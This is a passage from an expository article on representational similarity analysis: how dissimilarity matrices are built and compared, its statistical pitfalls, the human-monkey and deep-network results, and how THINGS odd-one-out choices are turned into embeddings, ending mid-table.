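# Representational similarity analysis and its limits: matching human choices and matching internal geometry

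## Representations, similarity and the question at issue

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems that process information, such as a human brain and an artificial neural network. Researchers show both systems the same items, work out which items each system treats as similar, and measure how far the two patterns of similarity agree. The method got its name in neuroscience in 2008. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers now use it as well, often to ask whether a network perceives or classifies things as people do. A simpler test is to check whether the network and the person give the same answers. Researchers disagree about how much the answers reveal about the patterns of similarity, and how much those patterns reveal about how the systems work internally.

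### Patterns of activity

A picture of a cat makes some neurons in a brain region fire strongly and others hardly at all. Neuroscientists treat the whole pattern, rather than any single neuron, as the representation of the cat. The pattern can be written as a vector, which is a list of numbers, one per neuron. An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers, and each unit also produces a number when the network receives an image or a sentence. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a list of neural responses as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron, so each object a person might see has its own point in that space.

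Researchers in this field use "representation" to mean the pattern of activity, written as a vector, that a system produces for an item. The word ordinarily implies more. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, note that a pattern represents something only if the system uses it for some computation, or at the very least if it carries information about the item. Researchers can compare two sets of activity patterns even when neither condition holds.

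Two systems usually can't be compared unit by unit, because nobody knows which unit in one corresponds to which in the other. In *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, Kriegeskorte (2009) thinks an exact neuron-to-neuron match is unlikely even between two members of one species. He likens the fine pattern of activity to a fingerprint, which differs from person to person although fingers do the same job in everyone. The measurements may also differ in kind. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records blood-flow signals from voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons, whereas an electrode can record a single cell. *Object representations match closely between man and monkey*, from the MRC CBU, describes a comparison of 316 voxels from human brains with 674 single cells from monkeys, in which no voxel had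 a matching cell.

### Comparing distances instead of units

RSA avoids the problem by comparing relations among items within each system. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to asking whether Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo have similar layouts, even though the cities differ enormously in area.

In an invented example, network A has two units and network B has three. Both receive pictures of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, and their units respond as follows.

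| Item | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 1 | 1.8, 1.4, 3 |
| Dog | 1, 2 | 1.0, 2.0, 3 |
| Car | 4, 5 | 0.4, 6.2, 3 |
| Truck | 5, 5 | 1.0, 7.0, 3 |

No unit in B responds to the four pictures as any unit in A does. But the straight-line distances between the points come out the same in both networks:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5.7 |
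| **Dog** | 1 | 0 | 4.2 | 5 |
| **Car** | 5 | 4.2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Truck** | 5.7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In each network, the two animals are close together, as are the two vehicles, and the two pairs are far apart. This set of distances is the system's representational geometry. A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) records the distances in a table, like the mileage chart in a road atlas. Its rows and columns correspond to items rather than units, so researchers can compare the RDMs of any two systems that saw the same items. RSA does this by correlating the entries of the two matrices.

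An RDM records which distinctions a system preserves and which it discards. Kriegeskorte and Kievit sketch ten hypothetical geometries for items of two categories. In one, the categories form separate clusters, and each item has its own position within its cluster. In another, all the items of a category fall on the same point, so the system retains only the category. Either geometry allows the items to be sorted by category without error. Kriegeskorte and Kievit count eight of the ten geometries in which the categories are distinguishable, so successful sorting is weak evidence of which geometry a system has.

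### How the idea developed

An old view, going back to Aristotle, held that a thing in the mind represents a thing in the world by resembling it. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the resemblance is instead between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations, which they called a second-order isomorphism. They argued that the internal representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. Psychologists of the time had no access to the representations themselves, so they worked from people's judgements of similarity. A technique called multidimensional scaling turns these judgements into a map where similar items sit close together.

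Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on the same idea in 1998. He argued that a visual system must represent the similarity between shapes and need not reconstruct the geometry of each one. He proposed a small set of modules, each responding most strongly to one reference shape and less strongly the more a new shape differs from it. Together, their responses place the new shape among the familiar ones. A commentary published alongside, *The notion of distal similarity is ill defined* (1998), objected that similarity among objects in the world has no clear definition, so Edelman had actually related one description to another. The objection is serious for a theory of how minds connect to the world, but it is less damaging to RSA when both sides of the comparison are patterns of activity.

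Another objection, which is harder for RSA to answer, is that distance is a poor model of human similarity. As *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts, Amos Tversky argued this in 1977 because people's judgements shift with context and are not symmetric, so how similar they find A to B can differ from how similar they find B to A. A table of distances is symmetric by construction and cannot represent this difference. Robert Nosofsky replied in 1986 that distances predict human judgements very well once each dimension is given a weight suited to the context. His reply preserves the geometric model but gives a person a different geometry in each context.

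The step from minds to networks came out of a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland had proposed that the meaning of a neural network's state depends on its distance from the network's other states. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this gave no way to tell when states of two networks mean the same thing. They argued that positions are comparable only in spaces with the same dimensions, and that deciding whether two dimensions are the same raises the original question again. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions need not match. One can compute the distances among the states in each network and correlate the two sets of distances, even if the networks have different numbers of units.

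Laakso and Cottrell compared internal distances in small networks that learned to sort 627 light readings from colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received the readings as decimals, some as binary digits and some as bumps of activity spread over several units. A fourth group received only each sample's serial number, which carried some information because the list ran in order of colour. Laakso and Cottrell thought of the four codes as the sense organs of four species. Networks that shared a code had internal distances that correlated above 0.87, and across the first three codes the correlations stayed above 0.8. In a second experiment, they varied the number of internal units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task, but among those with three to ten, the internal distances of networks trained on the same code still correlated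 at 0.934 on average. On the decimal code, the networks' internal distances correlated with the distances among the raw inputs at only 0.232, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

One result in Laakso and Cottrell's second experiment counts against their claim. Networks trained on decimals and networks trained on serial numbers learned the same five labels, yet their internal distances correlated at about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this to shorter training, which may be right. But the first three codes resembled one another before training, and the serial numbers did not resemble them, so this was a harder test of the claim. They published a longer account in 2000. Internal distances can also differ widely between much larger networks. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports typical correlations between 0.2 and 0.5 across a varied set of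 vision networks and 1,854 images, using a somewhat different measure, before any fitting to human data.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, named the method and made the RDM its common format. They wanted to connect three kinds of research that were hard to relate to one another: recordings of brain activity, measurements of behaviour, and computational models. Each can yield an RDM for the same items. To demonstrate the method, they compared fMRI patterns from early visual cortex and from a face-responsive region with models ranging from simple to complex. In the comparison of humans and monkeys from the same year, Kriegeskorte reports, the RDMs of the two species correlated in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. But human faces were more distinct from one another in the human data, and monkey and ape faces were more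 distinct in the monkey data. *The topology of representational geometry* says the paper introducing RSA has been cited over 3,300 times.

### Choices, inferred similarities and internal distances

A claim that a model resembles people may rest on any of three kinds of data.

The simplest way to compare a model with people is to compare their choices. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) defines behavioural agreement as the share of test items on which the model's answer matches the human answer. Agreement differs from accuracy because people make mistakes, and a human-like model should make the same ones. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) give the example of two equally accurate classifiers, one that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes bears for books.

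A researcher can also infer a similarity matrix from the choices. The project behind *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* drew on an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. It scored the similarity of two objects as the probability that people would reject the third, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. These probabilities came from a 66-dimensional model of the choices. The matrix covers every pair among 1,854 objects. Once converted to dissimilarities, it has the same form as an RDM, but the entries are inferred from choices rather than measured in the brain.

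Researchers compute the distances inside a system from its activity. These are easy to get for a network, because a researcher can read the activity of every unit. Getting them for a person requires brain imaging, which Xu and colleagues name as the main practical obstacle to this kind of work. The THINGS-data project had both human choices and brain recordings, and correlated the matrix inferred from choices with fMRI patterns for 720 of the objects and with magnetic recordings of brain activity for all 1,854.

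Behavioural alignment is the degree to which a model's choices agree with human choices. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Xu and colleagues warn that the border between the two is not strict. They count the confidence a network assigns to each possible answer as internal, although it is one step from the answer. A similarity matrix inferred from choices is the hardest case to classify, because it is derived entirely from behaviour but is often used as a substitute for the geometry of human representations.

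### The two inferences

The first inference is that if a model chooses as people do, it also arranges the items internally as people do. Cognitive scientists reason this way when they treat people as black boxes and infer their representations from their behaviour, which Muttenthaler and colleagues call the field's typical approach. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) set out the logic in symbols in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. Let f(x) be a system's internal representation of an item x, and let g be the readout that turns the representation into behaviour. If g(f(x)) differs from g′(f′(x)), where f′ and g′ are the representation and readout of a second system, then the two systems differ in f, in g or in both. Equal outputs don't show that the systems share either one, because a different readout can compensate for a different representation.

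There are still reasons to think the inference often holds. Some researchers argue that powerful networks converge on a shared way of representing the world, though Feather and colleagues answer that the best code depends on physical constraints, which differ between brains and computers. Xu and colleagues found that their measures of shared error correlate strongly with measures of internal similarity. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) showed mathematically that simple networks can share a function without sharing representations, and the reverse. But they also found that this freedom shrinks in networks whose output must survive noise in their connections.

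The second inference is that systems with matching geometry share features or a mechanism. This inference is common in practice. For example, *The topology of representational geometry* lists computational models that "faithfully represent the function of a brain region" among the things a correlation between RDMs can identify. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that such conclusions about mechanism can be wrong, and that these errors could explain why comparisons of primate vision with deep networks have produced contradictory findings.

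Both inferences matter when judging whether a model is human-like, because calling it human-like predicts how it will treat items nobody has tested yet. Suppose one network groups the cat with the dog because both are animals, and another groups them because both have fur. The two networks can make identical choices on cats, dogs, cars and trucks, and even produce identical RDMs. But given a cat, a snake and a teddy bear, the first network picks the teddy bear as the odd one out, while the second picks the snake.

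## How a correlation between dissimilarity matrices is computed

A researcher records a vector for each of N items in systems A and B, then computes the distance between every pair of vectors within each system. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four items and 4,186 for 92. An RDM contains each distance twice, above and below the diagonal, so the researcher lists only the distances in the upper triangle and correlates them with the matching list from the other system.

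Four items and one unit per system are enough for an example. The unit in A responds to the items with 0, 1, 4 and 6, and the unit in B with 0, 2, 5 and 6. The distances are the differences between these numbers:

| Pair of items | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| **System B** | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Pearson's correlation measures how close the two lists come to a straight-line relationship. If a and b are the lists and ā and b̄ their means, the formula is

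r = Σ(aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₖ − ā)² · Σ(bₖ − b̄)²]

In the example, the numerator is 15.5 and the denominator is 17.5, so r is 0.886. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the distances. The distances here are the whole numbers from 1 to 6, so they equal their ranks, and Spearman's correlation is also 0.886. Squaring all the distances doesn't change their order, so Spearman's correlation stays the same, but Pearson's rises to 0.899.

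### Measuring the distance between two patterns

Let x and y be a system's patterns for two items, with one number for each of P units. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_P − y_P)²]

Many analyses use the square of this distance. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) also divide the square by P, which makes brain regions of different sizes comparable.

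In a noisy system, the Euclidean distance has a practical meaning. If noise affects every neuron equally and independently, the distance determines how well an ideal observer could tell the two items apart from the neurons' activity, as Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, explain. Real noise is usually stronger in some voxels than in others, and neighbouring voxels often share it. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both problems. Its square is

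d²(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, a table of how much the noise varies in each voxel and how far it varies together in each pair. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to differences in noisy directions.

The correlation distance is 1 − r(x, y), where r is Pearson's correlation between the two patterns across units. It compares the shapes of the patterns and ignores their overall level and strength. It has been the most popular choice in brain imaging, partly because it subtracts each pattern's mean. A voxel pools the activity of many neurons, which exaggerates differences in overall activity, and subtracting the mean counteracts this. But the correlation distance can mislead when responses are weak. If two items evoke no response, their patterns are pure noise and correlate at about 0, so their distance is about 1 even though nothing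 in the activity distinguishes them.

### Comparing the two lists

Pearson's correlation is suitable if a model predicts how large the distances are relative to one another. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, preferred rank correlations for brain data because fMRI may distort distances in ways that preserve only their order. A model that predicts only whether two items belong to the same category gives many pairs the same distance, and Spearman's correlation tends to favour a model with such ties over a more detailed one that is true.

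Nili and colleagues therefore recommended Kendall's τ_A when some of the models predict ties. τ_A is the number of pairs of distances that are in the same order in both lists, minus the number that are in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, 13 of the 15 pairs agree and 2 disagree, so τ_A is 0.733. It is slow to compute for large matrices. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) introduced a faster substitute, ρ_a, that also handles ties correctly.

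Another option is cosine similarity, which is Pearson's formula without the subtraction of the means. It treats a distance of zero as meaningful, so unlike Pearson's correlation, it can distinguish two models that predict the same categories but different ratios of within-category to between-category distances.

All these measures treat the distances as if they were independent, which they are not. The distances for pairs 1–2 and 1–3 both depend on the measurement of item 1, so an error in that measurement affects both. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculated that the errors of two distances with an item in common correlate at 0.25, even when the noise in the patterns is independent and there are no true differences between them. They correct for this by whitening, which means rescaling the lists so that the errors become independent and equally large. The whitened Pearson correlation is

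r_w = (a − ā)ᵀ V⁻¹ (b − b̄) / √[(a − ā)ᵀ V⁻¹ (a − ā) · (b − b̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (b − b̄)]

where V is the covariance matrix of the errors in the distances. The correction grows with the number of items. With 40 items, noise moves all the distances up or down together, and this shared movement has 40 times the variance of most other patterns of error. In earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, ignoring the dependence led to 3–12% fewer correct choices between models than the best possible test made.

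The choice of formula makes a large difference to the number. These are the scores for the four-item example, with whitening for equal and independent noise:

| Comparison | Distances | Squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ_A | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Spearman | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Pearson | 0.886 | 0.899 |
| Whitened Pearson | – | 0.935 |
| Cosine | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Whitened cosine | – | 0.957 |

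The whitening formula applies to squared distances, so two cells are empty. A model that made all six distances equal would have a cosine of 0.899 with system A, which makes the cosine of 0.978 less impressive than it looks. Diedrichsen and colleagues advise comparing every model with an uninformative one like this. They also show that the whitened cosine, computed from ordinary squared distances with equal and independent noise, is identical to linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that machine-learning researchers use to compare networks. Different measures can rank the same models differently.

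### Changes that do and do not affect the score

Shifting, rotating or reflecting a set of points leaves the Euclidean distances between them unchanged. Enlarging the set equally in all directions multiplies every distance by the same factor, which cancels out in all the comparisons above. This is why the two invented networks described earlier produced identical RDMs for the cat, dog, car and truck. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen note that a given distance can come from a large difference in a few neurons or small differences in many. Recording one neuron at a time would clearly show which was the case, but the RDM would be the same for both.

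The correlation distance stays the same if every unit's response to an item is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount. Rotating the patterns usually changes it, because rotation changes the average response across units. Adding the same uneven pattern to the responses to all items usually changes it too.

Both distances depend on the scale of individual units. Suppose one unit responds with 1 to animals and 0 to vehicles, and another with 1 to large things and 0 to small ones. A mouse is then as far from an elephant as from a toy car. If the size unit's output triples, the mouse is three times as far from the elephant as from the toy car. The system has gained no information, and a later stage could undo the change by dividing by three. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) point out in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical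 Representation* that copying a unit has the same kind of effect as amplifying it. One extra copy doubles the unit's contribution to every squared Euclidean distance, just as multiplying its output by √2 would. Reversing the unit's sign changes none of these distances.

This dependence is a problem because the scale of a feature often doesn't show how much the system relies on it. *Representation Biases* describes a small network trained to make two independent yes-or-no classifications, one easy and one hard. Both classifications are read out from the last layer before the output in the same way, yet one feature can account for much more of the variation in that layer than the other. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem in a brain because it stays the same when a neuron's response and noise are amplified together. Most artificial networks always respond identically to the same input,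 so they have no noise against which to measure distances.

### Why noisy distances are too large

Measurement noise increases distances on average. Suppose two items evoke the same response in a neuron, but every measurement of the difference between them is off by +2 or −2. The squared difference is 4 in both cases, although the true value is 0. Diedrichsen and colleagues derive the general result that the expected squared distance exceeds the true one by the variance of the noise in the difference divided by the number of measurements averaged.

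If every pair of items is equally noisy, this bias adds the same constant to every squared distance, which doesn't affect correlations. The bias distorts the geometry when the noise differs between pairs. If a researcher discards some trials for one item because the participant made errors, that item's pattern becomes noisier and its distances to all other items grow. If the noise for two items is similar, perhaps because the scanner measured them close together in time, the distance between them shrinks.

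Cross-validation removes the bias by multiplying the difference from one run of the experiment by the difference from an independent run. In the example, the product is 4 when the two errors have the same sign and −4 when they have opposite signs, so it averages 0. If the true difference is 3, each run gives either 5 or 1. The four equally likely products are 25, 5, 5 and 1, which average 9, the correct squared distance.

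The cross-validated version of the squared Mahalanobis distance has the short name crossnobis:

c(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − y′)

Here x′ and y′ are the patterns for the same two items in an independent run. With more than two runs, researchers average over the possible pairings of runs. For example, *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space*, an fMRI study, used eight runs and estimated Σ from the signal its statistical model left unexplained. A crossnobis value can be negative, so it is not strictly a distance. Researchers should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros would bring the upward bias back.

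Cross-validation makes the estimates less precise. With M runs, the part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), so it doubles with two runs but rises by only a seventh with eight. Diedrichsen and colleagues compared the ordinary and cross-validated methods in simulations with four conditions and two models that grouped them differently. When the data contained only noise, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions, ordinary distances and Pearson's correlation favoured one model in 76.8% of the simulations, although neither was right. Cross-validated distances and cosine similarity favoured each model half the time. When the data also contained a signal, the cross-validated method chose the correct model more often, provided there were more than two runs. With independent noise, however, the ordinary method was always more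 accurate.

### The diagonal and the order of events

The diagonal of an RDM compares each item with itself. In the simplest kind of RDM, these entries are zero by definition, so they match in any two matrices, even unrelated ones. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) shows by simulation that including diagonal values can create convincing correlations between unrelated data sets. For example, if two unrelated matrices for 92 items each have distances with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, adding the 92 zeros to each list of 4,186 distances raises the correlation from 0 to 0.68.

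Researchers can still use the diagonal to check how reliable their measurements are, if they measure each item more than once and compare the repeated patterns. The same editorial recommends estimating the diagonal for this reason and then leaving it out when comparing matrices.

The order of events in an experiment can also create structure in the dissimilarity matrix. The blood-flow signal in fMRI peaks about six seconds after neural activity increases, so the responses to successive events overlap. Researchers separate them by regression. The estimated patterns then equal the true patterns plus an error of (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, where ε is the noise in the signal and X describes the response expected at each moment from the timing of the events. Because the error depends on X, conditions that tend to follow one another can have correlated errors, whether or not their true patterns are similar.

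*Representational structure or task structure* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) showed how large this effect can be. The researchers used fMRI data from a decision task with 16 conditions, where some conditions often came before certain others. In the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, the conditions fell into three groups that matched the structure of the task. The researchers then put random noise through the same analysis, and the resulting matrix explained 84% (±12 points) of the variance in the off-diagonal entries of the real one. False structure also appeared without the regression, when they compared raw patterns from scans of people at rest as if those people had been doing the task.

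Randomising the order of events and comparing patterns only between separate runs both reduce the bias, but some experiments allow neither. Cai and colleagues offer a Bayesian method that estimates the similarities from the raw signal, without first estimating a pattern for each condition. It greatly reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it when the signal is very weak.

In current practice, the choice of method depends mainly on the noise and on whether there are repeated measurements. If the repeats are independent and the models predict the ratios between distances, researchers can combine crossnobis distances with the whitened cosine. Without repeats, they can trust ordinary distances only if the noise is equal and independent across items. Otherwise even the order of the distances may be wrong, and researchers need a different experiment. The open-source Python package rsatoolbox, where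 Schütt and colleagues released their methods, includes both kinds of distance and the whitened cosine.

### The best possible score and the uncertainty around it

Even a perfect model would not correlate at 1 with noisy data. Researchers use the agreement among participants to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score a model can be expected to achieve. For an upper bound, they correlate each person's RDM with the average of all participants' RDMs. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's own noise. For a lower bound, they correlate each person's RDM with the average of everyone else's. This underestimates the ceiling because an average over a limited number of people only approximates the true matrix. With few participants, the bounds can be far apart, so a model may reach the ceiling simply because the data are too poor for its faults to show.

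Researchers also need to know whether a correlation could be due to chance. The standard test for a correlation is unsuitable because it assumes independent values, and the 4,186 distances between 92 items are not independent. A common solution is to shuffle the item labels of one matrix thousands of times and count how often the shuffled matrix correlates with the other matrix at least as strongly as the original did.

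Comparing two models is harder because the result has to hold for new people and usually for new items too. If a researcher tests only whether one model beats the other consistently across participants, the conclusion applies only to the items in the experiment. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that performed equally well on 1,000 items, then drew smaller samples of items for each experiment. By chance, one model fitted a given sample slightly better. In tests that allowed only for differences between people, this chance difference could be statistically significant, and adding participants made that more likely because it made the difference easier to detect. With 40 participants, the false positive rate was up to 60%, instead of the intended 5%.

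The solution is to resample both people and items. In a bootstrap, a computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculates the score. If it draws the same item twice, it leaves out the distance between the two copies. Schütt and colleagues found that resampling both factors at once counts the measurement noise three times, which makes the test too cautious. They correct the estimated variance by combining three bootstraps:

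corrected variance = 2 × (variance from resampling people + variance from resampling items) − variance from resampling both

In simulations, this estimate was accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 items. If a model has adjustable weights, researchers must also fit the weights on some people and items and test the model on others. Otherwise, more flexible models will have an unfair advantage.

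### Two early results

RSA became prominent through the comparison of humans and monkeys mentioned earlier. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, used 92 images of isolated objects, including faces, bodies, animals, natural objects and artefacts. Electrodes recorded the 674 monkey cells one at a time from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two animals. Four people saw the same images in an fMRI scanner, and the analysis used the 316 voxels in each person's IT cortex that responded most strongly to images in separate runs. The researchers used the correlation distance for both species and averaged the human RDMs.

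The human and monkey distances had a Pearson correlation of 0.49. In both species, animate and inanimate objects formed separate clusters, and the animate cluster was divided into faces and bodies. The split between animate and inanimate objects did not account for the whole match, because the distances also correlated at 0.51 among the animate objects and 0.20 among the inanimate ones. However, the correlation was only −0.05 among the 12 human faces and 0.12 among the 12 animal faces. Neither differed reliably from zero, but the test was weak because 12 images give only 66 pairs.

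In the same study, the RDMs of human IT and early visual cortex correlated at 0.38, compared with 0.49 for IT between species, although early visual cortex showed almost none of IT's prominent category clusters. Kriegeskorte and colleagues think both regions reflect similarities of shape. Shared noise may also have contributed to the correlation, since both matrices came from the same scans, and Cai and colleagues warn that fluctuations common to several brain regions can make their RDMs look alike. Shared noise is less of a concern for the comparison between species, which used completely separate experiments.

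Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then tested 37 model representations against IT, using the same 92 images and four more for the human data. Most of the models came from neuroscience or computer vision and had learned from few labelled images or none. The best of these, a combination of 27 models, reached a τ_A of 0.17 with human IT, against an estimated noise ceiling of 0.26 to 0.48. For a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled images, τ_A rose from 0.03 in the first layer to 0.24 in the seventh, just below the ceiling. It then fell to 0.13 in the eighth and final layer, which gives the network's score for each possible label and is therefore the layer closest to its choices.

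The researchers adjusted the network to reach the ceiling. Using 884 separate images, they trained three simple classifiers on the seventh layer to distinguish animate from inanimate objects, faces from other things, and bodies from other things. They then fitted one weight to each classifier and each layer to match the combined RDM to the human one as closely as possible. On images held out from the fitting, the combination reached 0.38. The abstract says the resulting representation "fully explained our IT data", but that applies only to the reweighted combination, not the network as trained. The ceiling was also wide and fairly easy to reach because the data came from only four people. The animate–inanimate classifier alone scored 0.25, slightly more than the entire seventh layer, although it assigns just one number to each image.

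## How human choices are turned into a similarity matrix

Because brain scans are expensive, many comparisons between networks and people rely on a matrix inferred from similarity judgements. How researchers infer it depends on the task, and for large sets of items they also need a statistical model of how people choose.

### Ratings, arrangements and odd-one-out choices

In the conventional task, people see two items at a time and rate their similarity on a numerical scale. The researcher averages the ratings for each pair and enters the averages in the matrix. A set of 96 images has 4,560 pairs. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, considered rating them all this way impractical, because it would take many hours over several sessions and people might change their criteria along the way.

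Mur and colleagues asked 16 people to drag the images around a circular area on a computer screen, placing similar images close together. Each move changes an image's distance to all the others, so one person could cover every pair in an hour. People first arranged the whole set and then a series of subsets, which a program chose to re-test the least certain distances. Using subsets also made it less of a problem that at most three items can all be equally far apart on a flat screen. People used the whole area even when there were few images, so a pair ended up farther apart in a small subset than in a large one. The researchers rescaled each arrangement to correct for this, then averaged the distances to get one matrix per person.

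In the odd-one-out task, rejecting one of the three items amounts to choosing the other two as the most similar pair. Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2016), in *Lens Depth Function and k-Relative Neighborhood Graph*, write the answer "A is the odd one out" as two inequalities:

d(A, B) > d(B, C) and d(A, C) > d(B, C)

The answer doesn't show whether A is farther from B or from C. But people only have to compare similarities, which researchers widely believe they do more reliably than rating them with numbers. Researchers also don't have to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale.

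The simplest way to calculate the similarity of objects A and B is to divide the number of trials in which people grouped them by the number in which both appeared. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) did this for 48 objects, using two or three answers to each of the 17,296 possible triplets. With 1,854 objects there are 1.06 billion triplets, too many to collect answers for them all, so researchers have to predict most of the answers.

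### The choice rule

Let S(a, b) be the similarity of items a and b. The usual model assumes that choices are partly random. It gives each of the three pairs in a triplet a weight that grows with the pair's similarity:

w(a, b) = exp(S(a, b)/T)

The probability of rejecting an item is the weight of the pair that remains, divided by the sum of all three weights:

P(a is the odd one out) = w(b, c) / [w(a, b) + w(a, c) + w(b, c)]

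This formula is a softmax, a standard way to turn any set of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The temperature T controls how random the choices are. Suppose the similarity is 2 for a cat and a dog, 1 for a dog and a car, and 0 for a cat and a car. At T = 1, the car is the odd one out 67% of the time, the cat 24% and the dog 9%. At T = 0.5, the car's share rises to 87%.

Adding the same number to all three similarities multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels out, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities. The randomness may come from one person answering inconsistently or from different people seeing different similarities. Zheng and colleagues pooled many people's answers and did not separate these two sources.

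### The THINGS choices

The largest collection of such choices comes from the THINGS project, which uses photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people, or about 380 per person. Participants worked online and saw one photograph of each object in a triplet. The responses cover less than half a percent of the possible triplets, and each pair of objects appeared together only about eight times on average.

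People often disagree about these triplets. To measure how much, the project had 30 people answer the same 1,000 triplets. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* describes how to turn the answers into a noise ceiling by leaving out one person and checking whether they agree with the majority answer of the other 29. On average, the person left out agreed 67.8% of the time, while guessing would give 33.3%. The estimates from Hebart and colleagues range from 67.7% to 68.9%.

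A person who saw the same triplet twice was more consistent, giving the same answer 86% of the time. This figure is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their answer. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement reflects real differences between people. If so, a matrix inferred from everyone's choices is an average that may not describe any one person well.

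### Inferring an embedding with SPoSE and VICE

Zheng and colleagues filled in the missing answers with a method called SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding). An embedding gives each object a vector. In SPoSE, the vectors contain no negative numbers, and the similarity of two objects is their dot product, which means multiplying the two values on each dimension and adding up the results. A computer starts with random vectors and adjusts them to make this quantity as small as possible:

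−Σ log P(observed choice) + λ Σ x

The first sum runs over all the responses and is small when the softmax rule gives high probability to the choices people made. The second adds up every value in every vector, so minimizing it pushes most of them towards zero. The researchers set λ, the strength of this push, by testing predictions on responses they had held back.

The researchers started with 1.45 million responses and 90 dimensions, and kept 49 dimensions after discarding the nearly empty ones. Half of the objects had non-zero values on 14 or fewer of these. Many dimensions are easy to name, such as "animal", "made of metal" or "red". Hebart and colleagues later fitted the larger data set and obtained 66 dimensions.

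The original embedding predicted 63.7% of choices in new triplets, where the best possible score was 67.3%. In a harder test, the researchers refitted the model without any triplet that contained two of their 48 fully tested objects. The similarities it predicted for those objects still correlated at 0.899 with the similarities they had counted from people's choices. This is good evidence that sparse data can be enough to infer the counts a full experiment would produce.

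Accuracy at predicting choices is weaker evidence about the vectors themselves. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) introduced Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings (VICE), which replaces SPoSE's penalty with an assumption that each value is either close to zero or drawn from a wide range. VICE estimates an average and an uncertainty for each value, and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects each have at least a 95% probability of a value above zero on it. On the THINGS data, VICE predicted 63.8% of choices with about 44 dimensions, and SPoSE predicted 63.7% with about 52. With a twentieth of the data, VICE was clearly more accurate, and SPoSE did little better than guessing.

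The researcher also partly chooses the measure of similarity. Zheng and colleagues tried Euclidean distances in place of dot products and found the predictions only slightly worse, but the two measures can rank pairs differently even when the vectors are the same. If a spoon has the value 1 on a single dimension for metal, a fork 1.1 and an anvil 3, the fork is most like the spoon by distance but most like the anvil by dot product, because 1.1 × 3 is more than 1.1 × 1. The axes also depend on the method. Rotating all the vectors together would leave every dot product unchanged, so the dimensions people can name come from the preference for non-negative values and zeros.

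### Equal choices with unequal distances

Two systems can make identical choices even if their distances differ considerably. Suppose systems A and B represent four items as points in three-dimensional space, with these distances:

| Pair of items | 1–2 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
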